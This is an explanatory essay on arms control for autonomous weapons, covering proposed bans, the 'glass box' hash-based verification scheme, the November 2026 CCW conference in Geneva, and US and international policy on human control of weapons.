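The treaty would ban the practice of letting a machine decide to attack. It would not ban sensors, processors or AI, which self-driving cars also need, or limit numbers of weapons, as Cold War treaties limited missiles. Altmann and Sauer model it on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That ban protects soldiers' eyes, but armies can still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances. The CCW has five protocols on particular weapons, and a ban on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. By April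 2017, 19 governments had called for such a ban.

Altmann had already worked out many of the details with the physicist Mark Gubrud in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). Their proposal would require a human decision for every target. It would exempt human-supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells if they protected a place or vehicle with people in it. Even these would have to wait as long as safely possible for a human decision, and could never fire at people by themselves.

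The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for limits on autonomous weapons, but not a close one. An army that gives up blinding lasers loses little, because it has many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Armies have a strong reason to want drones that can attack without an operator, because jamming can cut the link between the two. States have been much worse at keeping rules that deny them a large advantage. For example, rules against sinking merchant ships without warning collapsed in both world wars.

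Altmann and Sauer considered three alternatives to a ban. They rejected a moratorium on development and deployment because so much of the technology is civilian that any state could easily break it. They also rejected a code of conduct, under which states would promise good practice and stricter legal reviews of new weapons. Few states carry out legal reviews, and none has to share the results. Even if every state followed the code, it would address only the laws of war, and two swarms of autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis while complying with those laws.

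The third alternative was a deal among the leading military powers to keep swarms away from each other or to rule out attacks on certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer thought these powers would refuse to give up so much capability, and objected that the deal would do nothing for civilians. But a government that won't keep its swarms away from a rival's is even less likely to give up swarms altogether. Rivals could also check parts of such a deal from outside, an advantage that Altmann and Sauer don't mention. If armed drones had to stay 100 kilometres from the other side's ships, radar could detect a violation without anyone inspecting software. The gap would also give people time to react before a drone crossed it.

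### Why inspections are not enough

A ban on autonomy is much harder to check, because a weapon's autonomy may depend only on a software setting, which inspectors can't find by counting or measuring weapons. No armed force would let foreign inspectors read the software that runs its weapons, and even if one did, it could install a different version within minutes of their leaving.

Banning all uncrewed armed vehicles would avoid this problem, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, accepts that it is too late for such a ban, since too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

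Hardware can still provide some evidence. If inspectors found a depot of drones without antennas to receive an operator's commands, like those Russia reportedly used in Zaporizhzhia, they would have good reason to ask how the drones chose their targets. But finding antennas would not prove that operators used them.

Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare an autonomous mode for weapons that were officially under human control, but they expected the necessary testing to be too extensive to hide. That expectation is less reassuring now that developers can do much of the work in simulation, as they did for the program that beat an Air Force pilot in 2020.

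Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and that independent verification has declined for thirty years. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect unverified bans, such as those on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. But a state that secretly kept autonomous swarms could destroy a rival's fleet, a far greater loss than it could inflict by secretly keeping such bullets.

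### The glass box

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking, after an attack, whether a person ordered it. The state that carried out the attack would keep the evidence, and an international organisation would hold only its cryptographic hash, a code calculated from a digital file using a public formula. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so the organisation could detect tampering, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. One common type of hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a forger has no realistic chance of altering a record without changing its hash.

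Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire at a truck at 14:03:07. The system would work as follows.

1. The control station records the images the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device at the station stores a hash of this record with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are public.
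3. The drone fires at 14:03:08. A second glass box on board detects the shot and stores the time, along with a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The station immediately sends its hash and time to the drone, where the second glass box stores them too. This shows that the drone and the station were in contact.
5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes from both boxes. The hashes reveal nothing about the attack, so a spy who stole them would learn nothing useful.
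6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask for the original records. They calculate the hashes again, compare them with the stored ones, and check that the order came before the shot.

If the drone's box showed that it had fired at 14:03:06, the order could not have caused the shot.

Inspectors could check randomly chosen attacks or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. A drone that blows itself up would destroy its own glass box, so it would send its data to the station just before the attack. The station would store both hashes.

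Random checks can be effective even if inspectors examine few attacks. If they examine 1 per cent of attacks and a state makes 100 illegal ones, they have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of examining at least one of those. If the state makes only ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. These figures assume that every attack has a record and that the record of an illegal attack looks wrong.

### What the records cannot prove

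A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the glass box stored the hash, but not that the record was true. A state could film an officer pressing buttons while software chose the targets, and the hash of the staged recording would still match. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann adds that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

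A genuine record may also show very little human judgement. An officer who took one second to approve a target proposed by software would still meet the system's requirement for an order before the shot. Inspectors could at least see how long the officer took and what evidence was on the screen, which is more than the public knows about most attacks in Gaza. But they could not tell how often the officer rejected a proposal, because the system records only attacks.

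Every remotely operated weapon would need a registration and a glass box, but some armies now buy drones by the million and could keep several thousand unregistered. In a follow-up paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that routine inspections and national intelligence would reveal any violation large enough to threaten a country's security. They expected the risk of discovery to outweigh the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" of cheating. Several years of jamming in Ukraine have made those benefits less hypothetical. Under the ban, a drone that lost its link before an operator had chosen a target would have to hold fire, even though that is when both armies most want it to attack.

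The delay limits what the glass box can do for strategic stability. A check made months later can't reassure a government during a crisis, and a state that has obeyed the ban for ten years could still switch its weapons to autonomous mode on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for weapons that attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that issues of strategic concern might need stronger ones, which they did not specify. The glass box would therefore be better at discouraging unlawful killings than at preventing a first strike.

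### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, an expert group had instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes the agreed text, which defines such weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

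A review conference from 16 to 20 November had to decide the next step. Most states wanted to negotiate binding rules, though estimates of how many vary because they count different things. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. During the conference the campaign counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted to finish negotiating within a year, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

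Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed to a timetable for a binding instrument, and Britain did not join 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026). According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

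The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. At about two in the morning on Saturday they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed from the text. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

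The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the weaker wording, while Jurist and Løvold blame both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

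The new wording is a small advance on the old, because the group now has to draft an instrument and not only a list of elements for one. But Russia and the United States gave up nothing important, since either can still block the text in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary.

### What an agreed text might leave out

Even a binding protocol might do little for strategic stability. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reports, to ensure that weapons which select and attack targets without human intervention comply with the laws of war. Such a protocol would regulate these weapons, whereas Altmann and Sauer want to ban them. Two swarms guarding fleets far from any civilians might comply with the protocol and still destroy each other before anyone could intervene. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would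 protect civilians and also help stability by keeping rival swarms apart.

Løvold concludes that states which want strong rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, without the agreement of Russia, China or the United States. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage manufacturers and make autonomous attacks on people less acceptable. It would do much less to prevent an accidental war between major powers, because the countries whose swarms might meet would not be members. Members might also leave if they felt threatened, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

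### Voluntary rules and an agreement on incidents

Governments can also agree on confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without banning a weapon. The broadest so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding and provides no way to check compliance.

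Most of the declaration is about lawful and careful use. States that endorse it are also expected to test their systems, train operators to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These steps reduce opacity to operators, since an armed force that tests its weapons knows better what they will do, but a rival learns very little from them. An off switch is also of limited use if the fighting is over in seconds. Russia and China were not among the states that endorsed the declaration in 2023, so it did not cover the rivalries that most worry Altmann and Sauer.

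Horowitz's own proposal, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, deals more directly with opacity to rivals. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft and to meet regularly to discuss incidents. The new agreement would create a forum for governments to share information about deployments of weapons that use machine learning. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

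Such a forum could settle practical questions, including how to contact the operator of a drone that has strayed into another country's airspace. Players in the *Game of Drones* exercise had no way to do this. The forum would not slow the weapons down, and a government might not believe what its rival told it after a shooting.

The glass box could make those explanations more believable. Altmann suggests that states could use sealed records as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. In the earlier example of an unreliable weapon, an unsupported claim that the shot was an accident lowered the probability of a deliberate attack from 50 to 33 per cent. Suppose an honest government could always produce a convincing record of the fault, and a deliberate attacker could fake one only one time in ten. Producing the record would then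 lower the probability from 50 to 9 per cent. To help in a crisis, the government would have to release the record within hours and accept that its rival would learn something about how the weapon works.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Major powers have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States set out principles for nuclear-armed states in a joint paper in July 2022, which Horowitz cites as evidence that the three countries will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control such weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. He does not list Russia among the countries that have made such pledges.

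The pledges address speed at the most dangerous point by requiring a person to make the final decision, however fast events are moving. They don't address how that person learns what is happening. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still act on a false alarm from warning software. The Soviet Perimeter system might even have complied with the pledges, since in most accounts duty officers took the last step. Horowitz suggests a further agreement on human involvement in early warning.

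Outsiders cannot check any of these pledges, and none covers conventional drones. A drone swarm that destroyed a warning radar could start a nuclear crisis without breaking any pledge.

### American policy

*The Guardian* reported before the Geneva conference that the United States prefers each country to control its own weapons in line with the laws of war. The main US rules are in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person in the loop.

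Some of the directive's lesser-known requirements affect the risk of escalation. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. If armed forces applied this rule strictly, a drone could not keep searching for targets for weeks after a ceasefire, but two swarms could still exchange fire inside an area that both commanders had approved.

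A national policy is also easier to change than a treaty. The White House's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until September to update the directive, and by early November the Pentagon had also set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Officials who fear that rivals will delegate more decisions to machines have a reason to loosen the rules. Other governments have no say in such changes. They can read the published directive, but they can't check how an American drone is configured.
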